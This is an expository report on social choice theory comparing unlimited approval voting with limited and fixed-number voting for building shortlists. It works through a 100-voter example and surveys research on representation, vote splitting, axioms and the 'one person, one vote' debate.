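# Approval voting and limited voting for shortlisting

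## What is a group deciding when it votes for a shortlist?

Shortlisting reduces a large pool of options to a small set for closer examination or a final choice. Juries shortlist books, employers shortlist applicants, and cities shortlist projects that residents have proposed. Groups that shortlist by vote often ask their members to mark options without ranking them. Approval voting lets each voter mark any number of options, while limited voting sets a maximum. Under both rules, the options with the most marks fill the list. Social choice theory, a field shared by economics, political science and computer science, examines these rules and other ways that groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions.

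The two rules can produce quite different lists from the same voters. Which list is better depends on what the list is for.

### Why narrow the pool first?

Examining an option closely takes time and resources, so a group can rarely do it for every option. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, residents decide how to spend part of the city's money through participatory budgeting. *Shortlisting* (Elkind, Han and Xia, 2026) reports that the city receives over 1,000 proposals in each cycle, and that volunteers spend four months cutting them to about 20 for a city-wide vote. In the online game EteRNA, thousands of players propose designs for RNA molecules every week, but the laboratory can synthesise only a few. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (Procaccia, Reddi and Shah, 2012) describes how the players vote on which designs to make, and how experiments then determine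 which of those is best.

A second stage also makes sense because the first is unreliable. Lackner and Maly (2022) point out in *Approval-Based Shortlisting* that if voters had perfect judgement, the group could simply give the prize to the option with the most approvals. Opinions also change between rounds. In *Approval with Runoff*, Delemazure, Lang and colleagues (2022) study the shortest useful shortlist, two finalists for a single office, and suggest that the one or two weeks between rounds may be the main reason so many countries elect presidents this way. During that time, eliminated candidates negotiate over their support, the finalists debate, and some people change their minds about whether to vote. A shortlist vote is therefore a poor forecast of the final vote, and a group that treats it as one loses much of the benefit of a second round.

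Elkind and colleagues note, however, that if voters draw up the shortlist themselves instead of leaving it to a committee, they still have to consider the whole pool in the first round. Having two stages saves them effort only in the second, so it is important that the first ballot be quick to fill in.

### Why voters mark options and seldom rank them

*Participatory Budgeting* (2020) makes the usual case against ranking: putting as many as 20 projects in order is tiresome, so fewer residents vote, or they choose badly. Real pools can be much larger. Garg, Gelauff and colleagues (2019), in *Who is in Your Top Three?*, mention participatory budgets with up to 70 projects, and observe that voters in practice name a few favourites and leave the rest unordered. Practice has followed the argument. Of the 124 official ballots that Gelauff and Goel (2024), in *Rank, Pack, or Approve*, collected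 from one online platform, 79 asked voters to mark projects and 13 asked for a ranking, usually a short one. (The other 32 asked voters to choose projects whose total cost fitted the budget.)

There is some experimental support, but less than this popularity suggests. In *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023) recruited about 1,800 online workers, showed each of them one of four hypothetical city elections with 10 or 20 projects, and had them vote in one of six formats. People who marked up to a fixed number of projects finished soonest. They found the task easier than people who ranked every project did, and on average they gave their format the highest score for capturing their preferences, although a ranking carries more information. People who ranked were better at recalling their votes. A survey of the field, *The (Computational) Social Choice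 Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023), describes the same data more cautiously. It reports that most formats took about the same time, with marking slightly faster, and that only ranking by value for money was clearly slower.

It is also unclear whether a demanding ballot drives people away. In Gelauff and Goel's data, ballots with more projects took longer to complete, but voters did not abandon them more often. Most of those ballots asked for marks, so we can infer little about how voters would respond to a full ranking of 70 projects. The case against requiring one is partly extrapolation, but the number of judgements involved supports it. An approval ballot needs one yes-or-no judgement per option, while a full ranking of 70 options has to settle, directly or by implication, the order of 2,415 pairs. Limited voting falls in between, because a voter with more favourites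 than votes has to compare them.

Marks also leave out information about what voters want. Lackner and Skowron (2020) list the main omissions in *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*. A voter cannot show that two options belong together, or that the list should never include both. A mark has a fairly clear meaning, but a blank may mean that the voter opposes the option or doesn't care about it. In a large pool, the voter may never have looked at it. EteRNA's players typically do not consider all the designs, and Procaccia and colleagues describe a snowball effect in which designs that get votes early become more visible and so get even more.

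### Three aims for a shortlist

In *Multiwinner Voting*, Faliszewski, Skowron and colleagues (2017) classify elections with several winners by whether they seek excellence, diversity or proportional representation. *Selecting Interlacing Committees* (2025) still treats this as the standard classification. Diversity and proportionality both concern which voters find something they like on the list, and for a shortlist it is convenient to group them as representation. Work on two-stage choice adds the aim of not eliminating the option that ought to win in the end.

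**Listing the best options.** Here the voters act as judges, and each mark is evidence of an option's quality. The group assesses each option separately, without considering how the options fit together. *Properties of Multiwinner Voting Rules* (Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2015) compares a university that shortlists job applicants with an airline that picks a few films for its flights. The university should normally interview both or neither of two very similar applicants, whereas the airline should take at most one of two very similar films.

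Lackner and Maly formalize the idea as a condition called efficiency, which requires that no option on the list have fewer marks than an option left off it. For a list of fixed length, the only rule that meets this condition, apart from how ties are handled, is to take the options with the most marks. The condition also rules out proportional representation, which sometimes requires listing a minority's favourite instead of an option with more marks. Lackner and Maly describe the choice between efficiency and proportional representation as one between fairness to candidates and fairness to voters.

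**Representing the different groups of voters.** *Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules* (Lackner and Skowron, 2017) gives an example of how much the aims of excellence, proportionality and diversity can conflict. For three places, 66 of 100 voters mark a, b and c, 33 mark only d, and one marks only e. Each aim corresponds to a way of scoring a whole list by how many of each voter's marked options are on it. For excellence, each of those options earns one point. For proportionality, a voter's first option on the list earns 1 point, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, so a group that already has places finds it harder to get more. For diversity, a voter contributes one point if the list includes any of their marked options, no matter how many.

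| List | Excellence score | Proportionality score | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | **198** | 121 | 66 |
| a, b, d | 165 | **132** | 99 |
| a, d, e | 100 | 100 | **100** |

Each list is best on one measure and beaten on the other two. The first leaves 34 voters without any option they support. The last gives every voter one option they support, but it includes an option that only one person in a hundred supports, which would look odd on the shortlist for a prize.

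**Keeping the eventual winner on the list.** For EteRNA, a shortlist needs only one excellent design to succeed, because the laboratory will find it. Procaccia and colleagues assume that a true ranking exists and that votes are noisy evidence of it, and they look for the list most likely to contain the true best option. Since only one option can be best, that likelihood is the sum of the listed options' chances of being best. The group should therefore list the options with the highest individual chances.

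Choosing a shortlist that is likely to include the best option differs from trying to identify the true top few. An option that is dependably third best belongs in a true top three, but it has almost no chance of being the best, so a riskier option may be a better choice for the shortlist. The difference fades when votes are very noisy. Procaccia and colleagues prove that one scoring method, which counts how often voters prefer an option to each of the others, is then optimal for both goals.

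Often the right winner is whatever the group would have chosen with every option open, because there is no hidden truth to find. Elkind and colleagues (2026) call a shortlist good in this sense if it allows "recovery", meaning that the final decision, made from the list alone, must still meet the standard the group would apply to the full pool. They show that a representative list can fail this test. Suppose four voters have different favourites among five projects but share the same second choice, E. They will shortlist four projects and then fund two. At each stage, their standard is that no set of voters large enough to claim a place should all prefer some excluded project to every project chosen. With four places, each voter can claim one, so the shortlist must consist of the four favourites. With two places, it takes two voters to claim one. If two favourites are funded, the other two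 voters both prefer E, so every acceptable pair must include E, which is not on the shortlist.

They also consider recovery insufficient, because a list may lead to the right decision and still omit an option with wide support. The people who backed that option may stay away next time.

Researchers disagree about which aim a first round should serve. Faliszewski and colleagues classify shortlisting under excellence, as do Lackner and Maly, while Delemazure and colleagues leave the question open for elections with two finalists. Much of the disagreement depends on who the voters are. If they are experts estimating the same quality, differences between them are mostly error, and adding up their marks is a sensible way to reduce it. If they are residents who want different things, the vote is meant to record those differences, and a list that serves only the largest group leaves out what the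 other residents want.

### The rules and their notation

Let m be the number of options in the pool, n the number of voters and W the number of places on the shortlist. Where a ballot limits the number of marks, v is the limit. Write M_i for the set of options that voter i marks. The size of that set is the voter's *ballot size*. The *approval score* of an option x is the number of voters who marked it:

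s(x) = number of voters i with x in M_i

All the rules in the table below shortlist the W options with the highest approval scores, with some tie-break for the last place. They differ only in what they let a voter mark. (Other rules leave W open and let the votes determine the length of the list.)

| Rule | Marks on one ballot | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited approval | any number from 0 to m | approval voting, multi-winner approval voting |
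| Limited voting (v votes) | at most v | k-approval, in work on participatory budgeting |
| Exact-v ballot | exactly v | v-approval, t-approval or k-approval; Bloc if v = W |
| Single vote | one | single non-transferable vote (SNTV) |

Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn laid the foundations of the modern theory of approval voting in a 1978 paper. They had single-winner elections in mind, and later authors used the same ballot to fill lists with several places.

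"k-approval" means up to k marks in Fairstein and colleagues and exactly k in Garg and colleagues. Elsewhere k often stands for the length of the list, and in the EteRNA vote it stands for both the number of marks and the length of the list. Organisers who speak of "k-of-n" voting mean k marks among n options. This report calls that v-of-m, because n is the number of voters. In politics, "limited voting" normally means that voters have fewer votes than there are places, so v is smaller than W, but other authors use it for any cap, including one that equals or exceeds W. Below, it means any cap unless the text specifies the strict sense.

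### The worked example

This report compares the rules using one invented example, in which 100 voters fill three shortlist places from six options (n = 100, W = 3 and m = 6). Options A1, A2 and A3 are similar to one another, as are B1 and B2, while C is unlike the others.

| Voters | Ranking, best first | Options approved |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | A1, A2, A3, C, B1, B2 | A1, A2, A3 |
| 16 | A2, A1, C, A3, B1, B2 | A2, A1, C |
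| 28 | B1, C, B2, A1, A2, A3 | B1, C |
| 21 | B2, B1, C, A1, A2, A3 | B2, B1 |
| 8 | C, A1, A2, B1, B2, A3 | C, A1 |

Delemazure and colleagues call a record of this kind an approval-preference profile. Each voter ranks the options and approves everything above a cut-off point in the ranking. A real shortlisting ballot would collect only the approvals. The profile includes the rankings so that the same voters can also fill in ranked ballots, and so that one can check which of any two options a majority prefers.

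Voters are sincere unless otherwise noted. Under unlimited approval, they mark exactly the options in the last column. If a ballot allows fewer marks, they mark their highest-ranked options until their votes run out. If an exact-v ballot requires more marks than a voter has approved options, the voter also marks the next options in the ranking, even though he or she does not approve of them.

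## What do unlimited approval and a fixed number of votes each reward and penalise?

The 100 voters in the worked example keep the same preferences, so any change in the shortlist is due only to the type of ballot. The table gives each option's approval score when voters have one vote, two votes, exactly three votes, or as many as they like. The three shortlisted options are in bold.

| Option | One vote | Two votes | Exactly three votes | Unlimited approval |
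|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | **27** | **51** | **51** | **51** |
| A2 | 16 | **43** | **51** | 43 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 27 |
| B1 | **28** | **49** | 49 | **49** |
| B2 | **21** | 21 | 49 | 21 |
| C | 8 | 36 | **73** | **52** |

The four ballots produce four different lists, and only A1 is on all of them. A limit of *at most* three votes would give the same result as unlimited approval, because nobody here approves more than three options. So the last two columns differ only because some voters had to mark an option they do not approve.

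### First choices against broad support

C's score changes the most. Eight voters rank it first, 28 second, 37 third and 27 fourth. On an exact-v ballot sincere voters mark their top v options, so the score of an option x is

s_v(x) = p_1(x) + p_2(x) + … + p_v(x)

where p_j(x) is the number of voters who rank x in place j. Each additional vote adds one more rank to the sum, with the same weight as a first choice. C's score climbs from 8 to 36 to 73. B1 goes from 28 to 49 and then stays there, because nobody ranks it third.

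A single vote rewards an option for being somebody's favourite and doesn't record what else voters think of it. C would beat every other option in a one-to-one majority vote (the closest, against B1, goes 51 to 49), which makes it the Condorcet winner. With one vote each, C finishes fifth out of six. B2 gets the last place on the shortlist with 21 votes, though only those 21 voters approve of it. That may suit a group that wants every finalist to have enthusiastic backers, but leaving out C is a serious mistake if the group will later pick one winner by majority.

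Giving each voter more votes favours options with broad support, but crudely, because a third choice counts as much as a first. When voters must cast exactly three votes, C scores 73 although only 52 voters approve of it. The other 21 votes come from people who approve only of B2 and B1 but have to cast a third vote. Forced votes also decide the last place on the shortlist. Eight voters who approve only of C and A1 have to vote for A2 as well, which raises A2 from 43 to 51, above B1's 49. A2 takes B1's place although fewer voters approve of it, and 21 voters are left with a shortlist that includes nothing they approve of.

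### Similar options divide votes or fill the list together

Suppose someone enters a near-copy of B1, and B1's supporters are evenly split over which of the two they prefer. With one vote each, B1's 28 first choices become 14 for each option. B1, which previously had the most votes, drops off the shortlist, which is now A1, B2 and A2.

Under unlimited approval, the same copy does B1 much less harm. Everyone who approves B1 presumably approves the copy too, so both score 49 and tie for third place. But unlimited approval can reward copies. If C is copied instead, C and its copy score 52 each and A1 scores 51, so B1 is out and two of the three places go to practically the same option.

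Two votes per person give a mixture of these effects. The 28 voters who rank B1 first give their votes to B1 and its copy. The 21 who rank B2 first each give their remaining vote to either B1 or the copy. B1 and the copy finish on 39 and 38, and one of them still makes the list behind A1 and A2. Under a cap, a duplicate can also hurt an option it does not resemble. C falls from 36 to 8 because the 28 voters who used to give it their second vote now give that vote to the copy.

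Sivarajan (2016), in *A Generalization of the Minisum and Minimax Voting Methods*, gives small examples of both problems. In an election for one office where each voter has one vote, a conservative wins with 40% against two liberals with 31% and 29%, although 56% of voters prefer the leading liberal to him. When each voter has two votes, the leading liberal gets votes from 86% of voters, the other liberal from 64% and the conservative from 50%. In another example, 1,000 voters fill two places by marking two candidates each, and the four candidates form two like-minded pairs. Of these voters, 500 mark both members of one pair, 350 mark both members of the other, and 150 mark one candidate from each. The larger pair takes both places with 610 and 540 votes, and 350 people get neither of their choices. Choosing the more popular member of each pair would have left only 20 people with neither.

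The more similar options there are, the more votes each person needs to stop those options from dividing support. Elkind, Skowron and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Multiwinner Voting Rules Do?*, simulated elections in which 200 voters and 200 candidates are points on a plane, voters prefer the candidates nearest to them, and there are 20 places to fill. In one set of 10,000 elections, voters and candidates both clustered around a single centre. When each voter had 20 votes, the winners came less often from the centre than from a ring around it. The centre has the most voters but also the most candidates, who "steal points away" from each other. Twenty votes per person are too few to prevent this when many more than 20 candidates compete for the same voters.

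The lists in these simulations were also lopsided. Elkind and colleagues counted how many of the 20 winners fell in each quarter of the plane, where an even spread would put five in each. With the points clustered around one centre, the variance of these counts was 18.7 when voters had 20 votes and 3.3 when they had one. A likely reason is that voters with many votes mark whole neighbourhoods, so neighbouring candidates tend to win or lose together. A single vote favours spots that happen to have many voters and few candidates. Real pools do not look like random points on a plane, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that a generous cap produced division and crowding in the same elections.

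### When the ballot only records rejections

If voters must mark all options but one, each ballot shows only which option that voter likes least. *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules* (2021) describes the exact-v ballot as either approval of v options or disapproval of the other m - v. The second description is more useful when v is large. In Sivarajan's example, marking two of the three candidates amounts to voting against one, so the liberal's 86% means that 14% of voters ranked her last.

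In the worked example, when each voter has five votes, 57 voters leave out A3 and 43 leave out B2. The other four options all score 100, so they tie for three places and the shortlist depends on the tie-break. Giving each voter four votes works a little better and shortlists A1, C and B1, but A1 and C still score 100, although only about half the voters approve of either.

This problem is severe when a small jury votes on a large pool. If n voters each reject m - v options, they can reject at most n(m - v) different options in total. When m is at least n(m - v) + 2, two or more options receive no rejections, and the tie-break has to choose among them. For example, if ten jurors each reject two options from a pool of 50, at least 30 options have every juror's approval. This may be a sensible way to discard the worst entries, but it cannot produce a shortlist of five without a tie-break.

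### Where each voter draws the line

Under unlimited approval, voters never have to mark an option they dislike. But they must decide how many options to mark, which an exact-v ballot fixes for them, and the result can depend heavily on that decision. The two sets of ballots below fit the rankings in the worked example and are sincere, meaning that no voter skips an option and then marks one they rank lower.

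| Voters | If A's supporters mark generously | If B's supporters mark generously |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | A1, A2, A3 | A1 |
| 16 | A2, A1, C, A3 | A2 |
| 28 | B1 | B1, C, B2 |
| 21 | B2 | B2, B1, C |
| 8 | C | C |
| **Shortlist** | **A1, A2, A3** (43 each) | **C** (57), **B1, B2** (49 each) |

The two lists have no option in common. On the first, A3 ties with A1 and A2 even though all 100 voters rank both of them above it. With only two places, a tie-break could have listed A3 and left out an option that everybody prefers to it. *Evaluating the Properties of a First Choice Weighted Approval Voting System* (2020) describes the general weakness that when the same voters approve two options, the count does not show which one they prefer.

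Saari and Newenhizen (1988), in *The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems*, made this their main argument against approval voting. They showed that, for some electorates, sincere voting can produce any possible election result. This can happen even when there is a Condorcet winner, or when there are much stronger signs of agreement among the voters. In the worked example too, the Condorcet winner, C, appears on only one of the two lists.

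Brams, Fishburn and Merrill (1988), in *The responsiveness of approval voting*, accepted that results can vary like this but called it a virtue. They argued that the point at which a voter stops marking may show how strongly the voter feels, which a ranking does not, and that approval voting makes better choices because it captures some of this information. Saari and Newenhizen (1988) replied in *Is approval voting an 'unmitigated evil'?* that minor changes in what voters decide can change the outcome, and that the outcome can go against what voters really want.

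The two sides disagree about whether the point where a voter stops means anything. If the 28 voters stop after B1 because they would be sorry to see C on the list, the count ought to reflect that, but if they stop because they were tired or took "approve" to mean "love", the variation is noise. Which of these explanations holds seems to depend on the ballot's wording as much as on the rule. "Mark every applicant you think we should interview" gives voters a shared standard, unlike "mark the ones you like".

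An exact-v ballot avoids the problem by drawing every voter's line at the same rank. The result then depends only on the rankings (apart from ties), but that does not make it a better measure of what voters approve. The two counts need not resemble each other. *Voting, the symmetric group, and representation theory* (2007) uses approval-preference profiles like the worked example to compare approval voting with positional rules, which give a fixed number of points for each rank. The exact-v ballot is a positional rule that gives one point for each of the top v ranks and none for the rest. The paper proves that any gaps between the options' approval scores can occur together with any gaps between their positional scores, in infinitely many electorates. The theorem does not establish how often real electorates come near such extremes.

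### What a cap can cost

A Dutch health insurance company that elects its works council with an exact-v ballot asked three researchers for their opinion of the rule. Their paper, *Limited Voting for Better Representation?* (Venema-Los, Christoff and Grossi, 2024), describes two ways in which the cap can do harm. The researchers assume that a voter either approves an option or does not, has no favourites among the approved options, and is happier the more of them make the list.

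One drawback of a fixed number of votes is that a list can win when another list of the same length would be better for some voters and worse for none. Economists call such a list Pareto inefficient. Lackner and Skowron show that unlimited approval never selects one when voters have yes-or-no preferences. This is because the winning list has the highest total number of approvals, and a list that was better for some voters and worse for none would have a higher total.

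A cap on votes removes this protection. In an example from Venema-Los and colleagues, five voters each mark three of ten options to fill five places. The five winners get two or three marks each, and the five losers get one or none. Yet two of the voters approve of more of the losers than of the winners, and the other three approve of at least as many.

A fixed number of votes can keep a candidate whom every voter approves off the shortlist. Suppose there is one place and each voter has one vote. Two voters approve both x and z, and happen to vote for x. A third approves only z and votes for z. Then x wins by two votes to one, although all three voters approve z, because the first two could not vote for both.

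A fixed number of votes can also lower a list's total approval, the excellence score used earlier. Venema-Los and colleagues give an example with six voters, nine options, four places and one vote each. All six voters approve of the same five options. Four of them also approve of a private favourite that nobody else approves of, and use their single vote on it. The other two vote for two different options from the common five. Six options now have one vote each, and a tie-break may list the four private favourites, whose total approval is 4. Any four of the common options would have had a total of 24. With W places and n voters, the same construction can produce a list with a total of W when W × n was possible. That is 1/n of the best total, a fraction that approaches zero as n grows.

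The result does not depend on the tie. If each of the four private favourites has a second voter who approves it, and every further voter marks a different common option, the favourites win outright with a total approval of 8 out of a possible 4n. The construction does need about as many common options as voters, so that votes for them scatter. Twelve jurors choosing among 200 books can scatter their votes that thinly, but a thousand residents choosing among 30 projects cannot. The jury is the more typical case of shortlisting.

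Fixing the number of votes causes a modest loss of total approval in the worked example. The list chosen by unlimited approval has the highest possible total, 152. The total is 146 with exactly three votes, 143 with two and 121 with one, which is still about four-fifths of the highest.

Venema-Los and colleagues suggest that letting people cast *at most* v votes might soften some of their negative results, since nobody would have to vote for an option they do not approve. It would not help in the three-voter and six-voter cases above, where everyone has a single vote and casts it for an approved option.

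The assumption that voters have no favourites is more doubtful. If the two voters who marked x prefer it to z, replacing x with z would make them worse off, so x is no longer a Pareto failure. In that case, the cap has revealed a preference that an approval ballot would have hidden. Limiting votes gives some information about how strongly voters support an option but loses some about how widely it is supported. A model that leaves out strength of preference captures only the loss.

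*Limited Voting for More Diversity?*, an earlier version of the paper by Venema-Los, Christoff and Grossi, reports that they found no justification for a cap in general elections. It supports a cap only when voters fall into organised groups, where it can leave fewer people without anyone they approve of.

### What the axioms settle

Another way to compare voting rules is to list conditions that a good rule should meet and find which rules meet them all. Theorists have done this many times for approval voting, but they usually assume that voters submit approval ballots, so they can't ask whether voters should. Ceron and Gonzalez (2021), in *Approval voting without ballot restrictions*, drop that assumption. Their framework allows any kind of ballot, such as a set of marks, a ranking, or a grade for each option. They then impose three conditions on how the winners depend on the ballots.

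- *Consistency.* If two separate groups of voters each hold the election and some options win in both, then exactly those options win when the groups vote together.
- *Unbiasedness.* The rule favours no option and no voter. Whatever one set of voters can bring about for some options, any equally large set can bring about for any others.
- *No single voter overrides.* When one more voter joins, at least one of the previous winners is still among the winners.

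The rules that satisfy all three are what Ceron and Gonzalez call endorsement rules. These rules turn each ballot into a set of endorsed options, and the options with the most endorsements win. Unlimited approval, the single vote, the exact-v ballot and the ballot with at most v marks are all endorsement rules.

The third condition is the main one that excludes other rules. The Borda rule, which gives an option one point from each ballot for every option ranked below it, satisfies the first two conditions but fails the third. Suppose x leads y by one point, with z far behind, and a new voter ranks them y, z, x. That ballot gives y two points and x none, so y now wins alone and one person has replaced the entire result. Under an endorsement rule, a new ballot can change the gap between two options by at most one. If x was ahead, y can draw level but cannot pass it, so x remains among the winners.

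This is a good argument for counting marks if one dislikes a single ballot overturning a result, but it leaves open how many marks to allow. An endorsement rule may permit any ballot sizes, as long as voters who can endorse one set of options can endorse every other set of the same size. For example, a rule could require voters to endorse either one option or all but one. The conditions also leave open how to interpret a ballot. If voters give grades from 0 to 10, a rule might count every grade above 6 as an endorsement. It could even treat the same grades differently for voters of different ages, as long as every voter has some way to endorse each permitted set.

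Ceron and Gonzalez add two conditions to single out unlimited approval. *Refinement* requires that a voter who can endorse a set of options can also endorse any non-empty subset of it. An exact-v ballot fails this when v is greater than one, because voters cannot mark fewer than v options. *Opposite opinions* requires that every ballot has another that cancels it, leaving all options tied. Only unlimited approval satisfies all five conditions.

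A ballot with at most v marks passes Refinement, so the case against it rests entirely on cancellation. To cancel a ballot that marks only x, another voter has to mark everything except x, and any cap below m - 1 forbids that. With six options, someone might do this. With 200, hardly anyone will mark 199 options to oppose one, so the cap removes a freedom that voters would rarely use. The theorem also concerns which options come out on top, not which W options fill a list. It supports counting marks, but gives an organiser with a large pool little reason to prefer unlimited approval to a generous cap.

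## Does a voter who approves more options have more say?

Under unlimited approval, one voter may mark a single option while another marks five, and to many people the second voter seems to have five votes. Ben Koppelman, a North Dakota legislator, made this complaint about Fargo, which used approval voting in its local elections. He told a committee that such systems weaken "one man, one vote", while Fargo's mayor denied that approval voting dilutes anyone's vote (Thompson, 2023, *House committee considers bill to ban 'approval voting'*). Sharbono supported a later bill on the same "one man, one vote" principle (2025, *Do Pass Testimony of Doug Sharbono, citizen of North Dakota on HB1297*). The governor signed a ban in April 2025 (Gall, 2025, *Fargo’s odd voting system banned by North Dakota Legislature*).

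### "One person, one vote"

The objection is more than a century old. In *Brown v. Smallwood*, the Supreme Court of Minnesota struck down the method Duluth had used to elect a judge (Dibell, 1915). Voters could name a first choice, a second choice and any number of additional choices. If nobody had a majority of first choices, officials added the second choices. If there was still no majority, they added the rest, and the candidate with the most marks won. That last count was the same as unlimited approval, and in this election it included 18,860 marks from 12,313 voters.

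Dibell objected that one elector could vote for his candidate while another voted for three candidates opposing that candidate. Hallam, a dissenting judge, answered that every citizen had the same right to vote this way. The majority rejected this answer when it refused to rehear the case. In its view, other people's extra votes impaired a voter's vote for his favourite, even if he was free to cast extra votes too.

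Defenders of approval voting reply that every voter makes the same number of judgements, a yes or no for each option. Brams (1993), in *Approval Voting and the Good Society*, proposes replacing "one person, one vote" with "one candidate, one vote". Roberts, in *Approval voting satisfies "One man one vote" principle*, gives an example in which a liberal and two conservatives are tied. Two more people then vote, one for the liberal and the other for both conservatives. The election is still tied, so the second person's extra mark gave no advantage.

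The elector who worried the Minnesota court also gains nothing. If one person votes for x and another votes for the other three candidates, each of the four gains one vote, so the second person has only cancelled the first person's vote.

With three options, there is a very strong reply to the objection that approving more of them gives a voter more say. *Approval Voting*, an essay by one of the people who proposed the rule in the 1970s, compares it with a system in which each voter casts one vote, either for or against a candidate. With three candidates the two systems are equivalent, because approving two has the same effect on the gaps between the candidates' totals as casting a single vote against the third.

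### How many comparisons a ballot affects

These examples show that opposite ballots cancel, but not whether a voter who marks three of six options has as much influence as one who marks only one. We can compare the two voters by counting pairs of options.

A ballot affects the result only by changing the gap between one option and another. If a voter marks x and leaves y blank, x gains one vote on y. If the voter marks both or neither, the gap stays as it was. A ballot of size s therefore separates

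s(m - s)

pairs, because each of the s marked options gains on each of the m - s unmarked ones. With six options, ballots with one to five marks separate 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5 pairs. A voter who marks nothing or everything separates none, and Kilgour (2016), in *Approval elections with a variable number of winners*, treats both as not taking part.

By this measure, voters who mark half the pool have the most influence, so neither side of the debate is quite right. Marking more options can reduce a voter's influence. In a pool of six, a voter who goes from three marks to five separates five pairs of candidates instead of nine. In the Duluth election, which had four candidates, a voter who marked two would have had the most influence.

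The objection is weak in elections with three or four candidates but much stronger in large shortlisting pools. With 200 options, a ballot with one mark separates 199 pairs, and a ballot with ten marks separates 1,900. Hardly anybody will mark 100 options, so for the ballots people actually cast, influence grows almost in proportion to the number of marks.

For a shortlist, however, a pair of options matters only if one is on the list and the other is off it. In the worked example the list is C, A1 and B1, and the closest such pair is B1, with 49 votes, and A2, with 43. The 27 voters who marked A1, A2 and A3 each gave A2 one vote and B1 none, while the 28 who marked B1 and C did the reverse. Marking three options instead of two gave the 27 voters no extra influence here, because no voter can change this gap by more than one vote. Only the eight people who marked C and A1 had no effect on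 it.

Nine pairs have one option on each side of the cut. The ballot with three marks separates five of these pairs. The ballot for B1 and C has only two marks and separates fewer pairs overall, but it separates six of the nine, so the placement of marks can matter more than their number.

### The chance of changing the result

Fishburn and Brams (1981), in *Efficacy, power and equity under approval voting*, reached the same formula by asking how likely a ballot is to change who wins. They considered one voter and every possible combination of ballots from the others, all equally likely. For each combination they compared the winners if this voter abstained with the winners if he voted. With A and B for the two sets of winners, they measured the change as

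1 - (number of options in both A and B) / (number of options in A or B)

The average change is the ballot's *efficacy*. If a random draw breaks ties, efficacy is also how much the ballot raises the chance that one of its marked options wins.

One person's efficacy falls towards zero as the electorate grows, so Fishburn and Brams compared ballots by the ratio of their efficacies. They proved that with m options and a large electorate, the ratio for ballots with j and k marks approaches j(m - j) / [k(m - k)], because three-way near-ties become vanishingly rare compared with two-way ones. A ballot can then matter only if it includes one of the two leading options and omits the other, and a ballot with s marks does this for s(m - s) of the possible pairs.

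With three candidates, marking one is as effective as marking two. With four, marking two is a third more effective than marking one or three. With five, marking two or three is 50% more effective than marking one or four.

These results are for large electorates, and results for small juries can differ. With three candidates and three other voters, a vote for one candidate has 1.31 times the efficacy of a vote for two.

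Fishburn and Brams studied elections with one winner, but their argument also works for a shortlist. The close contest is then between the last option on the list and the first one left off. If every pair of options is equally likely to be in that position, the formula is unchanged.

That condition is doubtful in a large pool, where many options have no chance. Fishburn and Brams count only serious contenders in m, and an organiser should do the same. Suppose 12 of 200 books could plausibly finish near the cut. A juror who marks 30 books, only one of them a contender, separates 11 relevant pairs, while a juror who marks six books, all contenders, separates 36. The 200-option figures above therefore overstate the advantage of a long ballot unless its extra marks go to contenders.

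### Equal votes can still give unequal say

Giving everybody one vote gives every ballot the same efficacy, but Fishburn and Brams argue that the result is less fair. They consider voters who divide the candidates into those they like and those they dislike, with no preferences within either group. Each voter gains one unit of satisfaction if a liked candidate wins. Fishburn and Brams ask how much a voter can expect to gain by voting.

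Under a single vote, people who like several candidates partly work against themselves. A vote for x lowers the chances of all the others, including those the voter also likes. If a voter likes L of the m candidates, the expected gain is proportional to

(m - L) / (m - 1)

When each voter has a single vote and there are six candidates, a voter who likes one candidate gains five times as much from voting as a voter who likes five. Under approval voting, the gain is proportional to L(m - L), where m is the number of candidates and L is the number the voter likes. With six candidates, the largest gain is then 1.8 times the smallest. With ten candidates, the largest gain is 9 times the smallest under a single vote and 2.78 times under approval voting.

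The comparison assumes that each voter's satisfaction is equally valuable and that there is one winner. It still shows a weakness in "one person, one vote" as a standard, because giving everyone the same number of votes doesn't give equal say to people who want different numbers of options.

### When one group marks more than another

If ballot sizes vary at random among voters, the differences may largely cancel out. They are more worrying when one group tends to approve more options than another. In the worked example, 27 of A's supporters cast three votes each, for a total of 81, while 28 of B's supporters cast two each, for a total of 56. Each of the 27 casts 50% more votes than each of the 28, but separates only 12.5% more pairs of options.

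This difference does not affect the list, because the additional votes go to A3, which finishes far below the cut. But marking habits can decide the whole list, as the two sets of ballots in the previous section show. When only A's supporters marked generously, their options filled the list, although 57 of the 100 voters approved none of them.

A small jury has the same problem even without factions. Suppose nine jurors mark ten of 200 entries each and the tenth marks 60. The tenth juror's ballot favors one entry over another in 8,400 pairs, and each of the other ballots does so in 1,900. If two or three marks are enough for a place on the shortlist, the tenth juror's extra marks may decide many close cases.

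Whether this needs correcting depends on why some voters approve more options than others. They may support more of the options, or they may only have a looser idea of what "approve" means, and an organiser usually cannot tell which from the ballots.

### Splitting each voter's vote

The most direct remedy is the split vote, in which the options marked on a ballot share one point equally. A voter who marks two options gives each half a point, and one who marks three gives each a third. In the worked example, A1 scores 27/3 + 16/3 + 8/2 = 18.3. The last column shows a variant that subtracts points for blanks.

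| Option | Approval score | Split vote | Net split vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | **51** | **18.3** | **6.1** |
| A2 | 43 | 14.3 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 27 | 9.0 | -10.6 |
| B1 | **49** | **24.5** | **8.2** |
| B2 | 21 | 10.5 | -12.8 |
| C | **52** | **23.3** | **9.1** |

Splitting keeps the same options on the list but moves B1 from third to first. The people who marked B1 marked two options each, while most of those who marked A1 marked three.

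Brams and Kilgour (2010), in *Satisfaction approval voting*, derive this count from a measure of voter satisfaction. They define a voter's satisfaction as the fraction of the candidates they approved who win, and choose the set of winners with the greatest total satisfaction. They prove that this set always consists of the candidates with the highest split-vote totals, so the rule is easy to compute, and dividing each person's vote equally follows from maximizing satisfaction.

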